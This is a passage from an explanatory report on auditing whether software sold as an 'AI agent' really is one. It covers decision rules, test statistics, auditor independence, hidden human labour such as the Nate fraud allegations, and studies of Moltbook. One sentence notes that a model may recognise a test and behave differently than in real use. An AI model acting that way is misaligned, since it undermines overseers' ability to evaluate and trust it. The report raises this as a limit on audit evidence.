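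A finding also has to name the definition it applies, because definitions based on supervision can lead to the opposite conclusion. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a system as agentic to the degree that it pursues complex goals with limited supervision. Their example of a highly agentic system reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without waiting for approval. System A also does all of this, but in a fixed order.

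### A class, a level or a profile

A yes-or-no class is the most useful result for a buyer who wants to enforce a contract or challenge an advertisement, but it hides near misses. Bent points out that two systems with similar architectures can be classified differently because of details in how developers built and deployed them. A yes-or-no class would also give System B the same "no" as a program with no language model.

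Assigning levels to products ranks them, which makes it easier to attach controls to them. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale. At the first level, a person has to instruct every action. At the second, a person approves each action the system proposes. At the third, the system acts freely within a set scope. At the fourth, it can carry out complex goals from start to finish, and at the fifth, it runs without any oversight. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Its developers designed it for the second level, but many users choose "allow always" when it asks for permission, which in effect moves it to the fourth. The level therefore depends on how the product is configured.

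A profile keeps several results separate. Bent grades each of five dimensions as threshold, intermediate or advanced.

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Takes actions from a fixed set | Picks actions to suit the context and uses basic tools | Combines actions in new ways in unfamiliar settings |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Adjusts its approach to one narrow goal | Coordinates goals that affect one another | Forms abstract goals and revises its plans |
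| Temporal coherence | Keeps a short-term record of its state | Remembers earlier interactions and tracks tasks | Combines memories from several periods |
| Learning and adaptation | Improves through periodic retraining | Learns during use and handles common variations | Learns continuously and transfers what it has learned |
| Autonomy | Uses predetermined fallbacks for known errors | Diagnoses problems and picks a way to recover | Works out responses to new kinds of error |

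A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, reaches the intermediate level for temporal coherence and autonomy because it stores maps and returns to its charger. It does worse on the other three, and worst on learning. Unlike a class or a single level, the profile shows where a product is weak. But a script can reach the first level of autonomy, since predetermined fallbacks are enough. Bent also profiles only systems that meet three minimum requirements, including planning over several steps. System B would probably fail that requirement and get no profile, even though a profile would help most with borderline products like this.

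Bent assigned the levels by judgement and called the examples illustrative. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, make the dimensions easier to measure by collecting existing metrics for each. One metric for navigation is

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ),

where *N* is the number of attempts, *S*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* reaches the target and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the route taken. Another metric, for tool use, gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities.

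These metrics measure competence, not agency. The triangle that took 66 steps instead of 36 counted as an agent under Orseau and colleagues' method, but its SPL would be only 36/66 = 0.55. A script with the shortest route hard-coded would score 1.

Li and colleagues' ASTELD scheme has six axes: architecture, security, tool integration, execution, level of autonomy and deployment. Each has four or five categories, assigned from documentation, code repositories and other published evidence. The eight platforms they classified all had different profiles, but this is a weak test of the scheme because the categories allow 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 6,400 profiles, and Li and colleagues had kept only axes that separated at least two systems.

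The scheme is useful for comparing security and deployment. For example, none of the eight platforms both ran on the user's own device and had enterprise-grade security. The scheme is less useful for detecting agent washing because it classifies platforms, not the products built with them. A developer could build both System A and System C on n8n, the automation platform, and both would get the same profile. The execution axis comes closest to covering control flow, but no axis covers adaptation or goal persistence.

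A profile can also contain less information than it seems to. Ali and colleagues report on a trial in which a bank's panel watched demonstrations of ten agent platforms and scored each on nine dimensions, including memory, planning and protocol support. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of scores move together, was 0.98 out of a possible 1. If all nine dimensions varied equally, the average correlation *r* between two of them would satisfy

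0.98 = 9*r* / (1 + 8*r*),

which gives *r* ≈ 0.84. Such different abilities shouldn't rise and fall together so closely. Ali and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to a halo effect, in which a good demonstration raises every score. They recommend separate evidence for each dimension and separate scoring sessions or specialist panels.

In an audit for agent washing, the best report is probably a short list of each test's result, followed by a classification that the auditor derives from those results using a rule fixed in advance. Because the report includes the individual results, readers can apply a different rule to them.

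### A decision rule, worked through

The following rule is an illustration, not a standard. It classifies a product as an agent if the product meets three conditions:

- **It chooses its steps.** The code contains a loop in which a model or planner freely chooses the next step and receives the result.
- **It adapts.** In at least 15 of 20 runs, it finds a working response to a change that no branch in the code anticipates.
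- **It keeps its goal through interruptions.** It passes at least 15 of 20 runs in which the software stops halfway and restarts, and at least 15 of 20 in which it has to wait several days before acting.

A product must have all three properties because strength in one doesn't make up for the absence of another. If the auditor averaged the scores instead, a script could gain credit for its perfect restarts.

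The auditor can use the logs and the preference test only to veto a positive result. If replay shows that the product's actions don't depend on what it observes, or if the product divides a budget no more consistently than a random chooser, its successes may be luck and the auditor has to investigate. Passing these checks adds little support for a positive result, because scripts pass them easily. The result is "undetermined" if the auditor can't run a required test or can't explain a veto.

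The table applies the rule to the three constructed systems. The numbers are the invented results from the earlier tests, out of 20 runs.

| Evidence | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code allows | Fixed | Routed | Model-directed, with results returned to the model |
| Main channel confirms payments, then returns the money | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Restart halfway through the day | 20 | 20 | 19 |
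| Wait of five working days | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Replay: backup channel used after an error, then after a confirmation | Not needed | Not needed | 18, then 0 |
| Preference test | No budget to divide | No budget to divide | Not needed, because the goal sets the right answer |
| Class | Not an agent (stochastic pipeline) | Not an agent (routed workflow) | Agent |

The order of the tests can save money. Once a complete code inspection shows that System A is fixed, no later result can make it an agent under this rule, so the auditor can stop. System B also fails at this stage, but the other results are still useful if the buyer wants to know which faults the system's scripts can handle.

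System C's classification is less certain than it appears in the table, because the system got exactly the 15 passes required on the wait. If its true pass rate is 75%, the chance of getting at least 15 passes in another 20 runs is only about 62%. The rule also leaves out the reversed payment, on which System C passed 14 runs and would have failed if 15 had been required. An auditor who chose the challenges after seeing the results could therefore make System C pass or fail, so the rule needs to be dated and signed before testing begins.

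### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a large company audits 200 products that vendors call agents, and 40 of them really are. A test that is right 90% of the time on each class flags 36 of the 40 agents and 16 of the 160 workflows. It flags 52 products in all, of which 69% are agents. Of the 148 it doesn't flag, 144 are workflows, so a negative result is right 97% of the time.

The table shows the results of the same test when agents are rarer or more common.

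| Agents among the 200 products | Products flagged | Agents among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 32% |
| 20 | 36 | 50% |
| 40 | 52 | 69% |
| 100 | 100 | 90% |

Nobody has a reliable count of how many products sold as agents are agents. Ali and colleagues write that most of the enterprise deployments they observed were workflows with agentic steps, which suggests that fewer than half of these products are agents. The share also depends on how products are selected for audit. If buyers request audits only when they are suspicious, agents will be rarer among the audited products than in the market. An auditor should therefore report the test's error rates and show what the result would mean at several base rates.

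A second test helps, but how much depends on whether the two tests make the same mistakes. If each is wrong with probability *e*, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong about a product is

*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*).

Ghanem and Al-Bander use this relationship for two reviewers who may miss the same fault, and it applies equally to two tests. With *e* = 0.1 and independent errors, 1% of workflows wrongly pass both tests. Among the 200 products, an average of 32.4 agents and 1.6 workflows would pass both, so 95% of the products that passed would be agents. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of workflows wrongly pass both tests. An average of 34.2 agents and 8.8 workflows would then pass, and the share of agents would fall to 80%.

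Behavioural tests are likely to misclassify the same systems. A mature script with many fallbacks may keep working when its environment changes and also look responsive in its logs, so it could pass as an agent on both tests. Code inspection fails in different cases, such as when a script is written inside a prompt, so combining it with one behavioural test should protect against error better than combining two behavioural tests.

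### What a finding has to record

A finding applies to the configuration the auditor tested, and a small change to that configuration can make the finding out of date. The table shows an illustrative record for System C.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition and rule | The three-condition rule above, signed before testing |
| Version | Exact versions of the orchestration code, prompt and tools; name and version of the language model |
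| Settings | Model temperature; 200-call limit; £50,000 daily limit; clerk's approval above £10,000; notes empty at the start of each run |
| System boundary | Includes the model, notes and orchestration code; excludes the clerk, bank, suppliers, developers and model training |
| Access | Full source code, six months of logs and a working copy; no access to the model's weights |
| Runs | 20 for each condition, including the sham change; all runs reported |
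| Results | A pass count for each test, including the 14 of 20 for the reversed payment |
| Expiry | A change to the model, prompt, tools or approval settings |

The settings should come from the running system, because the configuration files may not match what the software loads. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a package that silently loads a reduced set of rules, which makes it a different component from the one its name and version suggest.

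Auditors need to consider where the system's boundary lies when a vendor divides a product into parts. The law firm Arthur Cox says that the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The principle also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This is a legal test of risk, but the same reasoning applies to an audit for agency. If a vendor sold System C's model and its payment tools as separate products, neither would show all four properties alone.

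Each set of records also needs a statement of what it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. They describe a survey of 3,413 public web addresses that excluded 82 because the software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, the software stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digital signature on such a record would be valid even though the record described only part of the page. Similarly, if an export of System C's log stopped after the first 10,000 entries, the auditor could draw conclusions only about those entries.

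The auditor should keep the individual scores as well as the averages. The bank in Ali and colleagues' trial didn't keep the individual scores, so nobody could calculate how closely its raters agreed.

### What documents alone can establish

Many buyers have only a brochure, a manual and perhaps a recorded demonstration. These can show what the vendor claims, which tools the product is supposed to have and where a human is supposed to approve its actions. If the vendor's technical manual describes a fixed sequence with no model choosing between steps, the auditor can also reasonably conclude that the product as documented isn't an agent, because a vendor has little reason to understate its product.

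Documents can't support a positive finding under the rule above. A diagram with a loop shows at most that the product could choose its steps, and a demonstration shows one path that the vendor selected. When an auditor has only this evidence, the right result is "claimed, not tested". The European Commission similarly holds that deciding whether a product is an AI system, a broader category, should rest on its specific architecture and functionality.

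The vendor's description of a system can still have legal effects. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. If these present a system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system may count as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them.

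A vendor that advertised its invoice software as an agent for any office decision, including hiring, might therefore take on duties it would have avoided with a more modest description. The guidelines are a draft from May 2026, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An auditor should still keep a dated copy of the brochure, because it may help establish the software's intended purpose even if it is poor evidence of agency.

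### Grading the auditor's independence

A finding also depends on who produced it and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes and using the lowest grade as the overall result.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | AI components shared with the product | Protection of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The product or its operators | Same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | The product's own account |
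| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the product can't edit but its provider can |
| 2 | An outside firm paid by the organisation under audit | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with outside witnesses, which reveal later changes |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor and has enforceable access | No shared trained component; fixed checks that others can repeat | Records from verified secure hardware, which also prevent fabrication at the start |

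If either side won't disclose which components it uses, the score on the second axis can't exceed 1. A named person has to sign the opinion, even if AI systems gathered most of the evidence.

The second axis matters because many auditors now use language models to read code and judge results. If the auditor's model belongs to the same family as the product's, it may overlook the same mistakes. Adding more models helps less than one might expect. For *n* judges whose errors have correlation ρ, the number of independent opinions is

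*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine language-model judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges were rating generated text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

They also apply the grades to an agent that checks purchases and invoices. In one version of the audit, an internal team uses the provider's logs and a second agent from the same model family. This audit gets an overall grade of 0 because it has no independent components. In their calculation, the second agent catches 9.9% of the faults the first one missed, and the team reports 60% of what it catches, so 5.9% of the visible faults reach the report. An outside firm with a different vendor's model, a fixed rule engine and protected records would report at least 77.3% of the faults in each of the four classes they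 considered.

These figures are based on assumed error rates, not measurements, and the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible assumptions. The comparison between types of independence is more useful than the exact numbers. In the same calculation, an outside firm that used the product's own model family would report 8.9% of faults in the worst case, while an internal team with different technology and protected records would report 51.6%. Hiring an outside auditor may therefore achieve little if it uses the same model family.

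Suppose the company that runs System C pays an outside firm to audit it. The firm uses fixed scripts on a separate data path to count passes, and a different vendor's model to help read the code. It would get 2 on the first axis and at least 2 on the second. If the finding relies on ordinary logs from the vendor's servers, the evidence gets 1, and so does the whole audit. Only records that support the opinion count towards this grade, so the firm could reach grade 2 by using the vendor's logs only to decide what to test, and basing the finding on signed, independently witnessed records of the code and its own test runs.

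## Cases in which the tests disagree

Code inspection, logs, and the adaptation and persistence tests can give conflicting results even when all of the results are correct, usually because the tests covered different components, people or lengths of time. A majority vote would hide these differences, so the auditor should instead find out what each test covered and where the system boundary lay.

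The table lists the usual results for seven kinds of product. The invoice products in this section, and their numbers, are invented for illustration.

| Product | Code | Logs | Adaptation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow that calls an agent as one step | Model-directed inside the step, not outside it | Fixed order overall, varied actions inside the step | Passes only for changes inside the step | Usually fails across days |
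| Fixed chain of model calls | Fixed | Same steps, but their output depends on earlier results | Passes | Often passes |
| Script that a model wrote once | Model-directed at installation, then fixed | Like any script's | Fails | Passes restarts, fails most delays |
| Scheduled job with its goal and memory in a database | Model-directed within each run | Short, separate runs | Passes | Passes only with the database |
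| Free loop with a dictated prompt | Model-directed in code, scripted in prompt | Nearly the same steps every time | Fails or varies | Passes restarts, otherwise varies |
| Product with a mode setting | Depends on the setting | A mixture, if the setting changed | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting |
| Service in which people do part of the work | Some work leaves the software | Highly responsive | Passes | Passes |

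### An agent inside a fixed workflow

Suppose a developer adds a tool-using loop to System A for invoices that don't match their purchase orders. Fixed code reads and checks each invoice as before. If the amounts differ by more than 2%, the code starts the loop to find out why. The loop's model can search the records and email the warehouse, and it returns either "pay" or "refuse", which the code then carries out.

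Both the classification and the behavioural results depend on where the auditor draws the boundary. The whole product is a routed workflow, because the model's answer picks one of two branches, but inside the loop the model chooses freely. If the auditor hides the delivery file, the loop may get the same information by email. The product doesn't adapt when the auditor blocks the main payment channel, because fixed code makes the payments.

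This is probably the most common of the seven cases, since Ali and colleagues wrote that most of the enterprise deployments they observed were workflows with agentic steps. The auditor can defend a finding of "workflow with a model-directed step" and should report the share of work that reaches that step. If 60 of 1,000 invoices reach it, a brochure's description of the whole product as an autonomous agent fits only 6% of its work. Even the loop would probably not count as an agent under the combined rule, because it starts over on every call and can't keep a goal for several days. The customer should still restrict and monitor the loop's tools, while code review covers most of the rest.

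### A fixed chain that adapts as a whole

Another version of the product calls a language model three times each morning, always in the same order. The first call summarises what happened to recent payments. The second plans how to pay that day's invoices, and the third turns the plan into a payment file with a channel, date and reference for each invoice. Code then sends the file to the bank.

In one payment workflow, the first model call summarizes the ledger, the second plans payments from the summary without access to the ledger, and the third only copies the plan into a payment file. Code sets every branch, so code inspection classifies the workflow as fixed. But when the bank starts returning payments sent through the main channel, the next summary mentions the returns and the next file uses the backup channel. None of the three calls could make this change alone.

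The inspection covered the order of the steps, but the model's choices are in the contents of the file. An auditor who examined only the vendor's code could mistake the file for ordinary data. Following it to the bank shows that it is a list of commands, and a model that writes its own commands counts as choosing freely. The results return through the ledger the next morning, so the product also has a loop that runs once a day.

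Whether that loop counts depends on how the auditor worded the rule before testing. If the rule accepts results that return in a later run, and the chain passes the other tests, the auditor can defend classifying it as an agent. If the rule requires results to return within the same run, the chain is classified as a "stochastic pipeline that adapts between runs". Under either wording, the customer needs to monitor the payment files, because nobody can list their possible contents by reading the code.

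The auditor can check how the chain adapts by replacing one morning's summary with an old one. If the product goes back to the main channel, the chain was relying on information in the summary.

### A script that a model wrote

Some products use a model only once, during installation. The model reads the company's records, tests the bank connection and writes a payment program, which then runs every day without calling a model. The installer contains a free loop, but the program it produces is fixed. If a vendor demonstrates only the installation, the customer doesn't see the program that will run every day.

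A program written by a model fails the adaptation test unless the model foresaw the fault and wrote a fallback. In this respect it is like a frozen policy. The auditor can defend classifying the program as a scripted workflow, with a note that a model wrote the script. The controls for a script are enough if somebody reviews the program before it runs, as they would a human programmer's work.

The finding may change if the product rewrites its own program. Suppose the orchestration code calls the model every Sunday to rewrite the program based on the week's errors. A one-day test would show no adaptation, while a two-week test might show it in all 20 runs. The auditor should report the delay as well as the pass. A fault that began at a random moment would last three and a half days on average, and suppliers could go unpaid until the next rewrite. If a developer has to start the rewrite, the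 adaptation comes from outside the boundary and doesn't count.

### A scheduled job with its goal in a database

In one case, a timer starts the product every four hours. The product reads its goal and notes from an outside database, works in a loop where it chooses each step, writes new notes and exits. It may pass every persistence test if the auditor's test copy includes the database, but without the database it has no goal and fails them all.

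Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, work in a similar way. The agents' software, OpenClaw, wakes each one at intervals of four hours or more (Li 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). The agent reads the site, decides whether to post, and goes dormant again. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files that define an agent's beliefs and posting rules and carry information between sessions.

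A product that is idle between runs can still be an autonomous agent, because its goal can persist in storage. Who else writes to that storage matters more than the idle time. If the purchasing department's software adds the entry "pay invoice 318 on Friday", passing the five-day wait shows only that the product can follow a reminder. The auditor can check by running the test 20 times with the goal left in place and other entries removed during the wait, then counting the passes.

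| Entries left in the database | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 16 |
| All except the product's own notes | 3 | 15 |
| All except entries from staff and other software | 15 | 4 |

The first product relies on its own notes, so the auditor can count its persistence towards a finding of "agent", as long as the report says that the database is inside the boundary. The second relies on reminders from elsewhere, so although it may choose its own steps, it doesn't keep track of unfinished work.

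### A free loop with a dictated prompt

Code inspection left one kind of product unresolved, recorded as "model-directed in code, scripted in prompt". Its logs from ordinary runs show nearly the same steps every time, because the prompt lists them. To find out whether the model is bound by the list, the auditor needs a situation the list doesn't cover, such as payments the bank confirms and later returns. A model that follows the prompt literally will keep using the main channel.

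The auditor then deletes the numbered steps from the prompt, leaves the goal in, and repeats the test. Suppose the product uses the backup channel in 4 of 20 runs with the steps and 17 of 20 without them. The model can adapt, but the vendor's prompt usually prevents it. The finding should describe the product that customers receive, so the auditor can defend a finding of "not an agent".

A result of 9 in 20 with the full prompt would be more awkward. It misses the threshold of 15, so the class is still "not an agent", but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%. The customer also can't treat the prompt as a reliable script, because the model departed from it in nearly half of the runs. The auditor should report the class and separately recommend the monitoring that a model-directed system needs.

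### One setting, two classes

A vendor could sell System A's fixed sequence and System C's loop as one product with a switch labelled "autonomous mode". The code would contain both, and the product's classification would depend on how the switch is set, much as the autonomy scores of AutoGen applications depended on their settings.

An auditor who didn't record which mode was on in each run could get a meaningless average. Suppose autonomous mode is on in 30% of the test runs and passes the adaptation test 85% of the time, while the fixed mode never passes. The overall pass rate would be 0.3 × 0.85, or about 26%, which looks like the result of a weak agent even though one mode usually passes and the other never does.

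The auditor can defend a separate finding for each of a product's modes, such as "agent in autonomous mode, stochastic pipeline otherwise". The report should state the default mode and who can change it. If the vendor can change the mode remotely, customers need a log of every change. If the model can change the mode, that is one more choice the model makes, so the auditor should test the product as a whole.

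The name of a setting can mislead. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes an instruction file that tells a Moltbook agent to operate with "LIMITED autonomy" and not to act when in doubt. The file makes the agent more cautious, so it may post less, but its model still judges whether there is any doubt and chooses the next step.

### When people do part of the work

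Hidden human labour can defeat every behavioural test, because people adapt to obstacles and remember unfinished work. A US criminal case shows how this might happen. Nate, a start-up founded in 2018, offered a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any retail site with one tap. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced fraud charges against its founder, Albert Saniger (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that recorded the automation rate.

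The US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), alleges in a parallel civil complaint that Saniger raised over $42 million. According to the complaint, he told an investor that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, when people were completing virtually every order. An employee of the same investor tried the app, and the purchase went through. Nate's engineers allegedly stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. They also had a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so workers could complete those people's later orders promptly.

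No court had ruled on these allegations when the law firm Quinn Emanuel published *The First Real Test* in June 2026. Saniger had pleaded not guilty, and the criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November. The firm describes this as the first case over AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

If the allegations are true, Nate would probably have passed an adaptation test that an auditor ran through the app alone, because its contractors could have coped with a redesigned checkout page or returned to an unfinished order the next day. In late 2021 Nate also began using bots, which the SEC says could buy only from sites they had been trained on. Saniger had warned investors in his pitch that bots crash whenever a shop changes its design. If Nate had replaced the contractors with bots, the service would have been more automated but would have done worse on the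 test.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports a case similar to Nate's, in which Presto Automation settled with the SEC over a voice system that supposedly replaced the people who take orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC alleged that the vast majority of orders needed human intervention.

An auditor who has the source code can check whether the software sends orders to a queue for staff. The most direct behavioural test is to run a copy that can't contact anyone outside. If the vendor refuses, the auditor can send a large batch of orders. A hundred workers who need five minutes for each purchase can complete 1,200 an hour, so a batch of 3,600 would take them three hours. Software can slow down under load too, so a delay is only a reason to investigate.

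The auditor should also use accounts that the vendor can't recognise, so that nobody can give them special treatment. A model may also recognise a test without the vendor's help. This weakens behavioural evidence because the model may then act differently than in real use, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains.

For a service like this, the auditor can defend a finding only about the part that runs without people. The auditor should report the share of cases that the software completes alone, then apply the tests to those cases. System C's clerk doesn't cause the same problem, because the documentation describes what the clerk does and the tests record handovers to the clerk as such.

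### Separating agents' posts from their owners' posts

Moltbook raised a similar problem on a much larger scale. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, and posts about machine consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans attracted worldwide attention. But Li reports that security researchers traced its claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that journalists found a flaw that let people post as any agent.

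Li tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes agents on a timer, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. The test uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3.

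Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The remaining accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify. None of six viral themes, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous account.

This test is biased against agents that choose when to post. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *q* each time. Over a long period, the coefficient of variation of its gaps is

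√(1 − *q*).

An agent that posts half the times it wakes scores 0.71, which the test classes as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. A plain script on a timer would score 0, the most "autonomous" score possible, yet Li treats one account's steady three-second gaps between comments as a sign of a script. The test may detect timers, but it can't show whether a model chose what to do when the timer went off.

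Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the main check relied on a shutdown of the site, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is weak support for the test, because every agent needed its owner's help to return, so an early return may show only that the owner was paying attention.

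The shutdown can also distort the measure. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours would have a coefficient of variation of 1.9, so it would count as human-influenced unless the analysis left out the long gap.

Other Moltbook studies reached different conclusions. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimated from posting patterns and profiles that people steered only 15–20% of active posters to some degree, and considered most of the rest fully autonomous. It first removed automated spam, which made up 58% of the posts it collected. *When Agents Talk* concludes that Moltbook agents are not fully autonomous, because people write the files that govern them. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) didn't verify that the accounts were non-human, and limits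 its conclusions to text that appears agent-written.

These studies disagree partly because they count different things as human direction. Li looks for people who prompt individual posts. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* also counts occasional guidance, and *When Agents Talk* counts the original configuration. System C would also be human-directed by that last standard, since its developers wrote its goal.

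Adaptation on Moltbook is just as hard to attribute. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and then drifted from their stated personas. The agents' saved memories might explain this, but so might owners who enjoyed the attention and prompted their agents more often.

Asking the agents doesn't help much. When *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) asked several agents to describe their posts, one answered that it wasn't performing for an audience. That answer came from the same configured model as the posts, and an owner could have influenced it in the same ways. From public data alone, an auditor could justify only a finding of "undetermined" for most accounts. With records of when owners sent prompts, the auditor could make a separate finding for each post.

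### Why agency depends on a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable. They use an existing definition, under which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can't check any of these properties without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Together, the four choices form a reference frame, and any measurement of agency is relative to it.

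The first source of disagreement is where an observer draws the system's boundary, which explains the conflicts over the agent inside a workflow, the outside database and the hidden workers. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. An observer could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. Moving the boundary can change key quantities, including which policy is best. The database can likewise count as part of the system or part of its surroundings, and Nate's service looks like an agent only if the boundary includes the contractors.

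The second property is being the source of an action. A bird that flaps its wings is the source of the flapping, but a wall that collapses under a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction depends on the choice of variables in a causal graph. In the fixed chain, a model chooses much of the content of the payment file but no model chooses the next step, so the result depends on which of these is the variable. The dictated prompt raises the same issue, because its author may be the source of the steps that the model takes.

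Goals are even harder to test, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be described as wanting 20°. Abel and colleagues also cite a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because the system then has no reason to prefer one choice over another. An observer therefore needs another principle for choosing between goals, such as preferring simple ones or ones that help to predict behaviour. The auditor has to decide which goal to test, because a product whose prompt dictates its steps pursues "follow these steps" almost perfectly but stops pursuing "pay every supplier" when the steps no longer work.

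Finally, observers have to agree on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A policy that maps each situation to an action can look adaptive because its output changes with the situation, or fixed because the same situation always produces the same output. This is why the tests disagree about the script that a model wrote. The script responds to every invoice but doesn't change its own rules, and whether a weekly rewrite counts as adaptation depends on the period the auditor considers.

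This explanation isn't needed for the product with a mode setting, because its two modes run different software and so can get different results even within a single frame.

### Whether every finding is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues describe the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary, which seems to leave an auditor able to conclude little. A vendor that dislikes one finding could pay for another audit with a wider boundary or an easier goal. Suppose a workflow has a 10% chance of wrongly passing under each of five frames, and the errors are independent. A vendor that could try all five would have a 41% chance of at least one false pass (1 − 0.9⁵). Errors under similar frames would probably be correlated, which would lower this figure, but the vendor would still gain from choosing a frame after seeing the results.

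Fixing the frame before testing removes that advantage. A car's speed depends on a reference frame too, but a speeding fine isn't arbitrary, because everyone understands that the limit is relative to the road. For System C, the auditor could disclose these four choices:

| Part of the frame | Choice |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The language model, saved notes and orchestration code, over ten working days |
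| Variables | Each tool call, its result, and whether the supplier receives the money |
| Goal | The documented goal, if it predicts the choices better than the scripts the auditor tried |
| Adaptation | A new way to pay after a lasting change that no branch in the code anticipates |

Disclosing a frame isn't enough to justify it, since a vendor could openly put its own developers inside the boundary. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one criterion might be how well it predicts or explains. An auditor can also judge a frame against the claim under examination. Nate told investors that its app could buy things "without human intervention", so the contractors belonged outside the boundary. If Nate had advertised a staffed shopping service, including them would have been reasonable.

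The argument also doesn't show that reasonable frames often disagree. It is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition and proof to later work. System A fails whether or not the boundary includes the ledger and whether the test lasts a day or a month. It would pass only if an auditor included the clerk or the developers. The scheduled job's result depends much more on the frame, since removing one database reverses it.

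If a brochure is too vague to settle the boundary, the auditor can choose two plausible boundaries in advance and report the result under each. If the results differ, the buyer and vendor need to agree on which boundary applies to their contract before either can rely on the word "agent".
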